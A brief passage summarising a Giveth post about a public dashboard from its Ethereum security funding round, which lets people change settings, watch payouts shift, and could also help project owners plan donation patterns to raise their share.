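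Giveth's *A Month Focused on Ethereum Security* describes a public dashboard, opened by Giveth after the security round, where people can change the settings and see how the payouts shift. The dashboard helps outsiders check the effect of each rule, but it could also help project owners work out which pattern of donations would bring them the most money next time.
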